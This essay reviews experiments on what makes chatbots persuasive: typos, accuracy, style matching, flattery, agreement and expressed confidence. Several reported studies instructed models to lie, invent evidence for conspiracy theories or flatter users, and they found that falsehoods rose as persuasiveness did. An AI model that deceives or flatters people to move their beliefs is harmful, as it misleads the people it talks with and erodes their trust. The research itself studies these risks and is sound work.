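In an early test, *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot* (Westerman, Cross and Lindmark, 2018), a researcher posed as a chatbot and answered participants' questions. The answers seemed less human when they contained typos. *Beyond Words* (2025) notes that most earlier studies of chatbots had found the same. Although people often make typos, readers may take an uncorrected one as a sign that nobody is paying attention.

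Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, argued that what matters is whether the chatbot corrects itself. They built a scripted chatbot so that they could control its mistakes exactly. In one version it wrote "helo" and then sent "*help". In an experiment with 518 people, the chatbot scored 4.07 out of 7 for humanness when it corrected its typos, 3.50 when it left them and 3.45 when it made none. A correction suggests that the writer is checking the conversation and cares about the impression it makes.

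Among people who saw the uncorrected typos, 38% could not correctly report them afterwards, probably because they had not noticed them. A correction makes a typo much harder to miss. But leaving out everyone who gave a wrong answer did not change the results, so inattention does not explain why uncorrected typos failed to make the chatbot seem human.

Corrected typos had less consistent effects on how useful the chatbot seemed. When people imagined asking a phone company for help, they expected more from an agent that had corrected a typo (5.12 out of 7, against 4.02 for one that had made none). In a live chat made up of personal questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, a corrected typo made the agent seem more human even when people knew it was a chatbot, though the effect was weaker than when they were unsure.

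These results are mostly about impressions of the agent, not changes of opinion. People were fairly consistently more willing to take a recommendation from an agent that had corrected a typo, which is the result closest to persuasion. But a service agent's recommendation is very different from an argument about parking charges. A user who learned that the mistakes were scripted might also trust the chatbot less.

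Seeming human may also matter less for persuasion than for liking. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read the same policy message labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or without a label. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive, though the researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 3 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. If readers are persuaded about equally by a message they believe a model wrote, a typo that makes the author seem human would do little to make the message more persuasive.

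A more modest benefit of humanlike design may be that it makes readers more forgiving. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments that minor errors seemed more normal when a chatbot seemed more human, and that this helped to keep users satisfied. On this account, seeming human makes a mistake less damaging, but the mistake itself doesn't help.

### Where better writing stops helping

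Basic correctness seems to matter only up to a threshold. A message that is off topic or argues for the wrong side persuades nobody of the intended position, but current models seldom write such messages. They also make so few spelling mistakes that removing the rest could hardly make them more persuasive, and the typo experiments provide no evidence that an occasional mistake ruins users' opinion of a chatbot.

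Clarity seems to keep helping beyond that threshold, with diminishing returns. The original complaints in the experiments by Shin and colleagues were already fairly easy to follow, averaging 4.7 out of 7 for clarity, and most would probably have earned full marks for legibility and staying on topic. Editing still made compensation more likely. But AI help made no difference to persuasion in the political paragraphs where it barely changed the impression they gave, which suggests that people who already write well have little to gain.

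Polish alone probably has little effect on political opinions. The most favourable estimate, 2.87 points, comes from the pairs that the models changed most, and it includes the effect of any information and confidence they added. If polish accounts for about half of that, as it seemed to for readers' impressions, its share would be around 1.5 points, but this is a guess because impressions and opinions may not change in proportion. Polish is more likely to explain a model's advantage over people who write poorly or in a hurry than over skilled writers, and it is a poor explanation for differences between current models.

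A mistake in the reasoning may have a different effect. The parking reply in which drivers "stay much longer" contradicts its own conclusion but would still score 3 out of 3 for task completion.

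## Experiments on factual errors that readers do or do not notice

A reader can catch a contradiction by reading closely but can easily miss a false statement about the world. True claims might persuade people better than false ones even when nobody checks them, or accuracy might help only because people sometimes find out that a claim is false.

### Advisers who are always right or always wrong

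In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by controlling both how often a model was right and whether people found out. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. Hidden instructions specified which answer the model should argue for and allowed it to lie.

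In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, the model argued for either the right answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all four. The researchers randomly decided which students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer to it. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

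| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a perfect record gave the model no clear advantage (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). With feedback, the record mattered a great deal, and a model that students knew had been right four times was very good at persuading them of something false. Part of that 67% may reflect students' distrust of their own fifth answer, since the feedback also showed them that they had been wrong on two questions they had felt sure about.

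Other students saw only a single line stating the model's answer. They switched to the wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for students who had a conversation in which the model argued for it.

Without feedback, students resisted some false answers, but mainly on subjects they knew. In the first two experiments, each student first discussed a question they had felt very sure about. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. A student who is sure and right often knows the reason, and can hold on to it when the model argues otherwise. But people usually ask for advice about things they are unsure of, and on the questions students felt least sure about, the model was no more persuasive when it was right. In the first experiment it did slightly better with false answers (82% against 76%), though that gap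 could be chance.

Jones and colleagues picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so the true answers may have sounded less plausible than true answers usually do. That would make the advantage of being right look smaller than it usually is.

Feedback also protected students less when they were unsure. In the first experiment, students who had just seen the model get four answers in a row wrong still sided with it 61% of the time on a question they knew little about. They realised it was often wrong, but thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

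### More claims, and more false ones

In the largest study of persuasion by language models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Like Jones's students without feedback, the participants weren't told which claims were correct. A version of GPT-4o with web search later scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models had made.

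The study's main purpose was to compare ways of making a model more persuasive, including using a larger model. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasive effect. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but it was too weak to distinguish from zero among models that companies had prepared by their own methods. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than another version that was presumably the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

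The researchers also tried two kinds of persuasion training. Training open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect. The second method used a "reward model", a separate model trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.32 points from a base of 7.3, and let a model small enough to fit on a laptop persuade as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

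The model's instructions mattered about as much. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best (10.60 points, against 8.34 for the plain instruction to be persuasive). Appealing to moral values and drawing people out did worse than the plain instruction. In a later version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better for a human persuader, for instance if people doubt that a machine can empathise.

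Personalisation added only 0.43 points to a base of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Some models received the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it, while others also received details such as age, education and party. These methods gave models information about the person rather than instructions to write like them.

Most of what raised persuasion also raised claim density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight instructions, the margin of error was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers estimated that claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the randomised conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

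The figure of 0.30 points per claim can be checked against the other results. Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the conversations that should persuade most, given their model, training, instruction and personalisation. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and contained 22.5 claims instead of 5.6. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would be worth

(22.5 − 5.6) × 0.30 ≈ 5.1 points

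which is most of the 6.5-point difference. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, worth about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained. It must have been selecting replies for something else as well, and the study doesn't show what.

About 81% of the claims were accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The table shows how four other changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

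| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model picks replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Llama 3.1 told to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

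The automatic scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. All of them came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate for newer models, where the drops are most striking.

In the most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. That works out to roughly seven false claims and sixteen true ones per conversation, compared with about one false and five true on average. Because people heard more of both, we can't conclude that the falsehoods made the models more persuasive.

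Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were a by-product of making many claims. Their evidence is that Llama did not become more persuasive when it was allowed to fabricate, and that conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The Llama result is weak support, since the instruction changed accuracy by only 2.5 points. The comparison across conditions is better evidence, but it only tested whether false claims persuade more than true ones, not how much less they might persuade. In their 2026 debates, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, which suggests that the false claims also contributed to persuasion.

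### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most of the issues in the political study were matters of policy, so truth was not consistently on one side. Conspiracy theories give a clearer test because they are usually false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, and people rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first three experiments, an automatic fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

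The models were allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows how far they moved people's belief, and how many of their supporting claims were false when they argued for the theory. Belief change is measured from each person's starting point, with no control group, because earlier similar experiments had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

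| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
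| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were free to lie, the true side had no consistent advantage. Gemini was more persuasive when it argued against the theories and Claude when it argued for them, while the differences for GPT-4o were small and could be due to chance. The models that lied most were not the most persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok, and it raised belief the most, though the models differ in many other ways. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to support it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

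People who heard false arguments didn't think less of the model. With the first version of GPT-4o, they rated arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than arguments against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more from them. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after arguments for the theory than after arguments against it. This may be partly because they already found the theory somewhat plausible, so a model that supported it agreed with them, while one that argued against it implied they had been fooled.

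The true side did have an advantage in two other respects. With the same version of GPT-4o, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. People in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share of people who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 points, and the share who would probably publish one attacking it rose by 22.2. Arguments in favour had much less effect. Even Claude's arguments increased the share who would probably publish a supportive post by only 8.8 points, just short of statistical significance.

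Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when a false statement could damage their reputation. This would fit Chaiken's sufficiency threshold, since people may want to be surer of a claim before repeating it in public than before privately finding it plausible.

### How an accuracy rule weakens a false case

Telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its persuasive effect from 11.9 points to 4.6 when it argued for conspiracy theories, but made little difference when it argued against them. Because the instruction changed the text that readers saw, the effect could fall without readers spotting any falsehoods.

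In 14.8% of the conversations where the model should have supported the theory, it didn't really try. Often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. If m is the average change in the other 85.2%, then

0.852 × m − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

which gives m ≈ 7.8. So when the model did make the case, it moved people by about 7.8 points instead of 11.9. On this estimate, slightly more than half of the fall came from a weaker case and the rest from conversations where the model changed sides or refused. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the refusals.

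Requiring a model to be accurate would weaken its case for a false theory because good evidence for such a theory is scarce. A model that may lie can invent the document or witness the theory needs, but one that has to be accurate can only use suggestive facts, such as that governments have kept other programmes secret. Such facts can still mislead, which philosophers and psychologists call "paltering". The requirement would weaken the case against a false theory much less, because plenty of true evidence supports that case. When standard GPT-4o argued against the theories, only 4.5% of its claims were false to begin with.

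One result fits this explanation poorly. In the second experiment, where the model could lie, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. In the third, where the model had to be accurate, the most accurate quarter raised belief by only 5.1 points. If accuracy alone weakened the case, these figures should be closer. The accurate conversations in the second experiment may have been about theories with more truth in them, or the instruction to be accurate may have changed the model's tone as well as its facts, for example by making it add qualifications. The researchers did not test this, so the difference may reflect expressed confidence as much as accuracy.

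The experiment is also some evidence against the idea that the number of claims alone persuades people. Conversations in both the second and third experiments contained an average of about 12 relevant, checkable claims, but persuasion for the false side fell by more than 60% from the second to the third. However, the average combines arguments for and against the theories, and a model that drifts into arguing for the other side makes fewer claims for its assigned side.

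Costello and colleagues recruited people separately for the experiments with and without the accuracy instruction, so they did not randomly assign who got the instruction. Participants were 59 years old on average in the second experiment and 48 in the third. But the arguments against conspiracy theories worked about equally well in both, so the age difference probably doesn't explain much.

### When the falsehoods come to light

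For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory then learned that the model might have lied to them. They also talked with a second model that rebutted each false claim. One participant was at first 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, then 99% sure after a conversation full of invented evidence, and 10% sure after the correction.

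The false claims had raised belief while readers did not notice the errors. After the correction, belief fell by an average of 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where people had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

However, the correction also revealed that the first model had been trying to deceive, and it was itself a second persuasive conversation, which could have lowered belief even in someone who had never heard the lies. People also rated their belief straight afterwards, when it would have been awkward to stand by a theory they had just been told was built on false claims. The recovery may also have been incomplete. In the first experiment, belief fell 12.1 points below its starting level among people who had only heard arguments against their theory, about twice the drop among those who had been misled and then corrected. Some of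 that gap may be because the second model was asked to rebut particular claims rather than the whole theory.

### Conversational delivery and the option to check

Outside an experiment, nobody tells readers which answers are wrong, so they have to check for themselves. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people less suspicious of wrong answers, and whether a tool for checking the answers helps. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style.

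The errors in the answers were obvious. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives the example that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People still found the false information more credible from the more conversational assistant, which means that they doubted it less, not necessarily that they believed it. Liao and Sundar argue that a conversational manner has this effect because it suppresses the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and have no feel for human judgement or emotion.

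The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the assistant. One had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had a button that people had to press to check the answer before going on, one had the same button but made it optional, and one had neither. McVerry reports that the warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button, and that nearly half of participants checked the answer when they had the option.

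Those who chose to press a button may already have had doubts, as may the people who bought information in Sah and colleagues' experiment. This objection doesn't apply where pressing the button was compulsory. A bigger limitation is that every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner also helps true answers. If it does, it is a general advantage and not a special danger of misinformation.

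Warning people about a chatbot's motive may reduce its persuasiveness more than warning them about its mistakes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less if they knew it was trying to persuade them. The persuasion knowledge model predicts this effect, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a false claim. Such a warning would also make people more wary of a chatbot whose claims were all true.

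*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools available. Some types of user always checked its answers, and others never did. A warm manner made people agree with more of the chatbot's wrong answers. The share of people who check answers in everyday use is probably well below the half that Liao and Sundar observed, because their participants had been asked to test an unfamiliar health assistant and the button was right next to the answer.

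## Experiments in which a model matches the user's style

Only two experiments seem to have tested whether a model is more persuasive when it matches its users' style. Both were reported in student theses, and neither found a benefit. Liao and Sundar found that a conversational manner can make even false health advice seem more credible, but their chatbots did not adjust their manner to each user.

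### Debates with a matched and a mismatched chatbot

In a University of Chicago thesis, *Large-scale Linguistic Mimicry* (2024), GPT-4 imitated users' style about as well as people naturally imitate each other in conversation. But in a survey experiment, arguments in the reader's style were no more effective than generic ones. The public abstract gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, so a modest benefit is still possible.

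In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, McMahon (2026) had 20 people, mostly students and acquaintances, each hold six short debates with GPT-4o-mini. The model argued against the participant's opinion on everyday subjects, such as whether schools should group classes by ability. It tried to write like the participant in three debates and differently in the other three. On average, participants moved 5.7 points out of 100 towards the model's position when it tried to match their style and 7.2 points when it tried to write differently.

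The difference between the two versions was not significant (p = 0.97), so the mismatched version's higher average is not evidence that mismatching works. McMahon's test ranks participants by how much more one version moved them than the other, and the ranks favouring each version had almost equal totals. The higher average therefore probably came from a few people who moved a long way. Five people moved away from the mismatched version's position, and one moved away from the matched version's. McMahon takes this as a sign that mismatching polarises people, but with 20 participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

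The two versions also differed less in style than McMahon intended. The prompts specified style-matching scores of 0.80 and 0.25, but the averages were 0.58 and 0.52. The larger difference was that the matched version repeated participants' own words about twice as often, so the experiment mainly compared a chatbot that echoed people's vocabulary with one that avoided it. Participants rated the matched version's way of communicating as slightly more similar to their own (2.95 out of 5, against 2.42), but that difference could also be due to chance.

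The matched and mismatched versions differed in more than style. To make the mismatched version sound natural, McMahon had it play either an analyst who kept to facts and evidence or a policy adviser who wrote formally about effects on society. Arguing from facts worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' political study, so the analyst might have persuaded people in any style. The matched version was more limited in what it could argue because it had to reuse the participant's words. One participant complained that it "just repeated the same structure and arguments".

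The large published experiment closest to a test of style matching varied the model's personality. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 British adults talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about subjects such as higher taxes on the rich. The model argued for or against, in the language of either an extrovert or an introvert. Each personality moved people by about 0.2 on a five-point scale, or about 5 points out of 100. Whether the model's personality resembled the participant's made no significant difference.

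Eder and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ruijten with a similar result. Dominant people preferred a dominant computer system and submissive people a submissive one, but the match didn't make the system more persuasive. They also cite two studies in which matching did help. Matz and colleagues found that messages from a language model worked better when they fitted the reader's personality, and Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found a small benefit for political advertisements. However, advertisements written for extroverts and introverts may make different appeals as well as use different styles.

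### The sample that a one-point effect would need

Any effect of style matching may well be small. Giving models personal information about the user added less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. Eder and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

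Suppose that opinion changes on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20 points. One point is then 0.05 standard deviations, and the test would need

900 × (0.2 / 0.05)² = 14,400

people. If the standard deviation were 15 points, it would need about 8,100. Either sample is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost 77,000 people.

McMahon's design needs fewer people because each contributes six debates instead of one. If changes in a person's opinions on different subjects are unrelated, a sixth of the sample, or 2,400 people, is enough. By the same calculation, a study with 20 people could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more, which exceeds the total shift in opinion that either version produced. Even with 1,000 participants, Eder and colleagues' study could have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points.

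### Whether people prefer a chatbot like themselves

There is more evidence on how similarity affects liking, and it is more favourable. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), 100 people completed a personality questionnaire and then each chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1. One version imitated the person's scores on five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and the other had the opposite scores. People felt closer to the matching version, by 0.57 standard deviations, and 64% preferred it.

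However, the version that imitated people also wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones. People tend to describe themselves as agreeable, so the opposite of their personality is often disagreeable, and few people would enjoy talking to it. The preference for the version that imitated them was indeed stronger among people who scored high on agreeableness.

Another experiment by Castiello and colleagues, which compared an anxious chatbot with a calm one, is less open to this objection. People generally preferred the calm one, but the more anxious they were, the closer they felt to the anxious one. Similarity seems to have made people feel closer to the chatbot even when it meant the chatbot was gloomier.

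Introverts are an exception. In a third experiment by Castiello and colleagues, extroverts felt closer to an extroverted chatbot than other people did, but introverts showed no such preference for an introverted one. Eder and colleagues found that introverts trusted an introverted model less than extroverts did. They suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going when the model is also reserved.

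The experiment that came closest to varying style alone was Brandt and Wang's *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), in which 162 Americans chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot. For half of them, a program analysed the function words in their last five messages before each reply and turned the result into an instruction for the chatbot, such as to adopt a casual and friendly tone. For the other half, the chatbot kept to one friendly, moderately formal style. People were more satisfied with the fixed-style chatbot, found it more personal and even thought it adapted to them more (4.14 out of 5, against 3.74).

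The preregistered experiment had seven main outcomes, and none of the differences between the two styles would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The difference in satisfaction came closest (p = 0.009), while the differences in trust and rapport were not significant even without a correction. The evidence that the fixed style seemed more adaptive is stronger (p = 0.003).

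Brandt and Wang conclude that an adaptive style can feel less personal. Their experiment provides little evidence about whether more matching is better or worse, because the average style-matching score was about the same for both chatbots. The fixed chatbot's score fell as the conversation went on, while the adaptive one's stayed steadier. The experiment also didn't measure persuasion.

### Less trust but slightly larger donations

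Matching might make a chatbot more likeable without making people more willing to do what it asks. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Britain and the European Union chat for three minutes with a version of GPT-4o that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Its personality did not depend on the user's.

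People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet gave them slightly more of an imaginary €10. The difference in donations was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and explained only about 1% of their variation. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities (p = 0.07).

Among individuals, however, trust and giving went together. Each extra point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. The pessimistic chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on competence, so they should have received

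0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

less per person. They received slightly more, which suggests that trust was not what made people give. Generous people may simply rate a charity's chatbot more kindly. Participants also rated the chatbot after deciding on their donation, so some may have trusted it more because they had just given to its cause.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes the same gap in recent donation experiments, where a chatbot's style changed trust and empathy without consistently changing what people gave. So if people trust a chatbot more when it is similar to them, that is weak evidence that it would persuade them.

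### Taking the user's side

In most studies of "personalised" persuasion, researchers tell the model to tailor its replies to the user's opinions or demographics, and much of this research doesn't examine style. If a chatbot knew that the woman who complained about parking charges owned a shop, for example, it could explain how the charges would affect shopkeepers without changing its style. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes matching someone's way of communicating from matching their personality and from tailoring a message to attributes such as their demographics.

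Agreeing with users is different from matching their style. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, people rated a model that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. But their opinions moved more towards the model's side when it disagreed with them. Part of this shift may be a statistical artefact. People who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which looks like movement towards a model that disagrees with them. The experiment had no control group to measure this drift.

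Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement and flattery separately. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o that either took the user's side or kept presenting both sides, and either praised the user warmly or remained neutral. The table shows how authentic each version seemed and how many people with an initial positive or negative opinion kept or strengthened it.

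| Version of the chatbot | Perceived authenticity, out of 7 | Kept or strengthened their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Took the user's side, with praise | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Presented both sides, with praise | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Took the user's side, without praise | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Presented both sides, without praise | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when the chatbot was neutral and less authentic when it was full of praise. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, since agreement looks more like a tactic when it comes with praise. One participant compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Without the praise, some people took the agreement as a sign that their arguments were good.

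Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in opinion. But that test combined supporters and opponents of driverless cars, and a chatbot that takes everyone's side pushes the two groups in opposite directions, so their changes could cancel out in the average. The last column of the table avoids this problem, but it includes people whose opinions didn't change, and Sun and Wang present it as exploratory.

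*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) examined flattery and agreement in spoken conversations between 616 people and GPT-4o about a contested political topic. Flattery and agreement affected how people experienced the conversation but did not affect their change of opinion. However, nearly every conversation contained this behaviour, so there were few without it for comparison.

### Why matching might not persuade

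One possible reason is that people don't notice the adaptation. This would matter if matching works by showing goodwill, as communication accommodation theory suggests, but less if it works through processing fluency, which doesn't depend on readers noticing the adaptation. McMahon's participants did find the matched version easier to understand (4.00 out of 5, against 3.16) and less mentally demanding. These were the only two of eleven survey comparisons to reach significance, so either could be due to chance. People who understood the arguments better also trusted the chatbot more, but they were not more persuaded.

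Brandt and Wang suspect that their adaptive chatbot seemed to have an unstable personality. A person's style usually stays fairly constant within a conversation, so a chatbot that becomes chattier or more formal with each message may seem inconsistent. Brandt and Wang did not test this explanation directly. One test would be to have a chatbot adapt once, after the user's first few messages, and then keep that style.

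A matched style may also be wrong for the task. If the woman asks about parking charges in casual lower case, a reply in the same style may sound like a neighbour's opinion when she wanted an adviser's. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people can find an informal style unsuitable when they have a task to complete. In its own experiment, however, people who had to find an embassy on a map were more satisfied with a friendly chatbot than with a curt one, and tended to succeed more often. People with plain written instructions did best. The friendly chatbot also repeated its directions when people seemed confused, so its tone may not have been what helped.

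McMahon's preferred explanation is that matching the user's style made the model seem less expert. The mismatched version tended to use longer words and a more formal tone, which may have made it sound more knowledgeable. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that complex sentences may make language models seem expert, although their mediation analysis indicated that complexity alone did not explain why the models were persuasive. McMahon also found that people who trusted the matched version more tended to be less persuaded by it (a correlation of −0.52), perhaps because they saw it as honest but not very bright.

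The debate format may have worked against matching. McMahon cites a study of couples' conversations by Bowen and colleagues. Closer style matching was associated with better feelings when one partner was describing a personal worry, but with worse feelings when the couple were discussing a problem in their relationship. Matching may therefore intensify whatever mood a conversation already has. Talking to a chatbot that contradicts everything the user says is more like a quarrel than a comforting talk, and having one's own words repeated back during a quarrel can seem condescending.

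A researcher could separate these explanations by having a model write each argument once and then reword it for each reader, keeping the claims and length the same. The researcher could then test McMahon's explanation by telling some readers that the argument came from an expert. If matching fails because it makes the writer sound less knowledgeable, it should work better when readers already believe the writer is an expert.

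## Experiments that vary how sure a model sounds

Researchers can vary expressed confidence more easily than style, because they can add "I'm not sure, but" to an answer without changing the rest. Most who have done this wanted to stop people from accepting wrong answers rather than to find out what persuades them, so they usually measured how much people relied on the answers.

### Hedges on medical answers

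Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 Americans answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people would know the answers to. Most participants also saw answers that were presented as coming from a fictional search engine but came from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). All participants could search the Internet.

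| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No search engine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the search engine | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in its answers, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use it, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges. But a direct comparison of first-person and impersonal hedges found a significant difference only in willingness to use the search engine, so the results don't show that first-person hedges work better. Kim and colleagues also cite marketing research by Oba and Berger in which first-person hedges ("I feel like") were more persuasive than impersonal ones ("It feels like").

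The gain in accuracy seems to have come from people becoming warier of the search engine in general. The hedges were random, so they gave no information about which answers to doubt, and people who saw first-person hedges did about as well on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Since the search engine was right only half the time, and people without it got 74% right, almost anything that made people rely on it less would have helped. With a more accurate search engine, the same hedges might have lowered accuracy.

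Hedges also prompted some checking. People who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Sah and colleagues likewise found that human advisers' confidence discouraged people from checking.

The choice of words can matter much more than these results suggest. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% if it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% if it began "I am certain it's". These people probably had little besides the phrase to judge by, whereas Kim's participants saw a full answer with links to sources. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, too few to measure small differences between phrases reliably.

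Later experiments suggest that the effect of expressing doubt depends on which part of an answer the doubt applies to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues about single tokens (words or parts of words), about relations within an answer and about the answer as a whole. Token-level cues made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at spotting its errors. Cues about relations made people click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the cues as a substitute for checking. Kim's verbal hedges had the opposite effect.

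Cues about relations or the whole answer also made people less sure of their own final answers. Kim and colleagues found that hedges had the same effect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were slightly surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 7. By contrast, in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), general information about the risks of asking language models about health lowered people's trust in the models but not their confidence in deciding when to rely on one. A general warning, like the random hedges in Kim's study, can't help people identify which answers are wrong.

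### Two assistants with the same ten answers

An invented example shows how much hedges can help when they fall on the doubtful answers. Two assistants give the same ten answers to two-option questions, and seven are right. One assistant sounds sure every time. The other, the selective assistant, sounds sure of six answers, all of them right, and unsure of four, only one of which is right. The table shows what a user gains by following each assistant in different ways.

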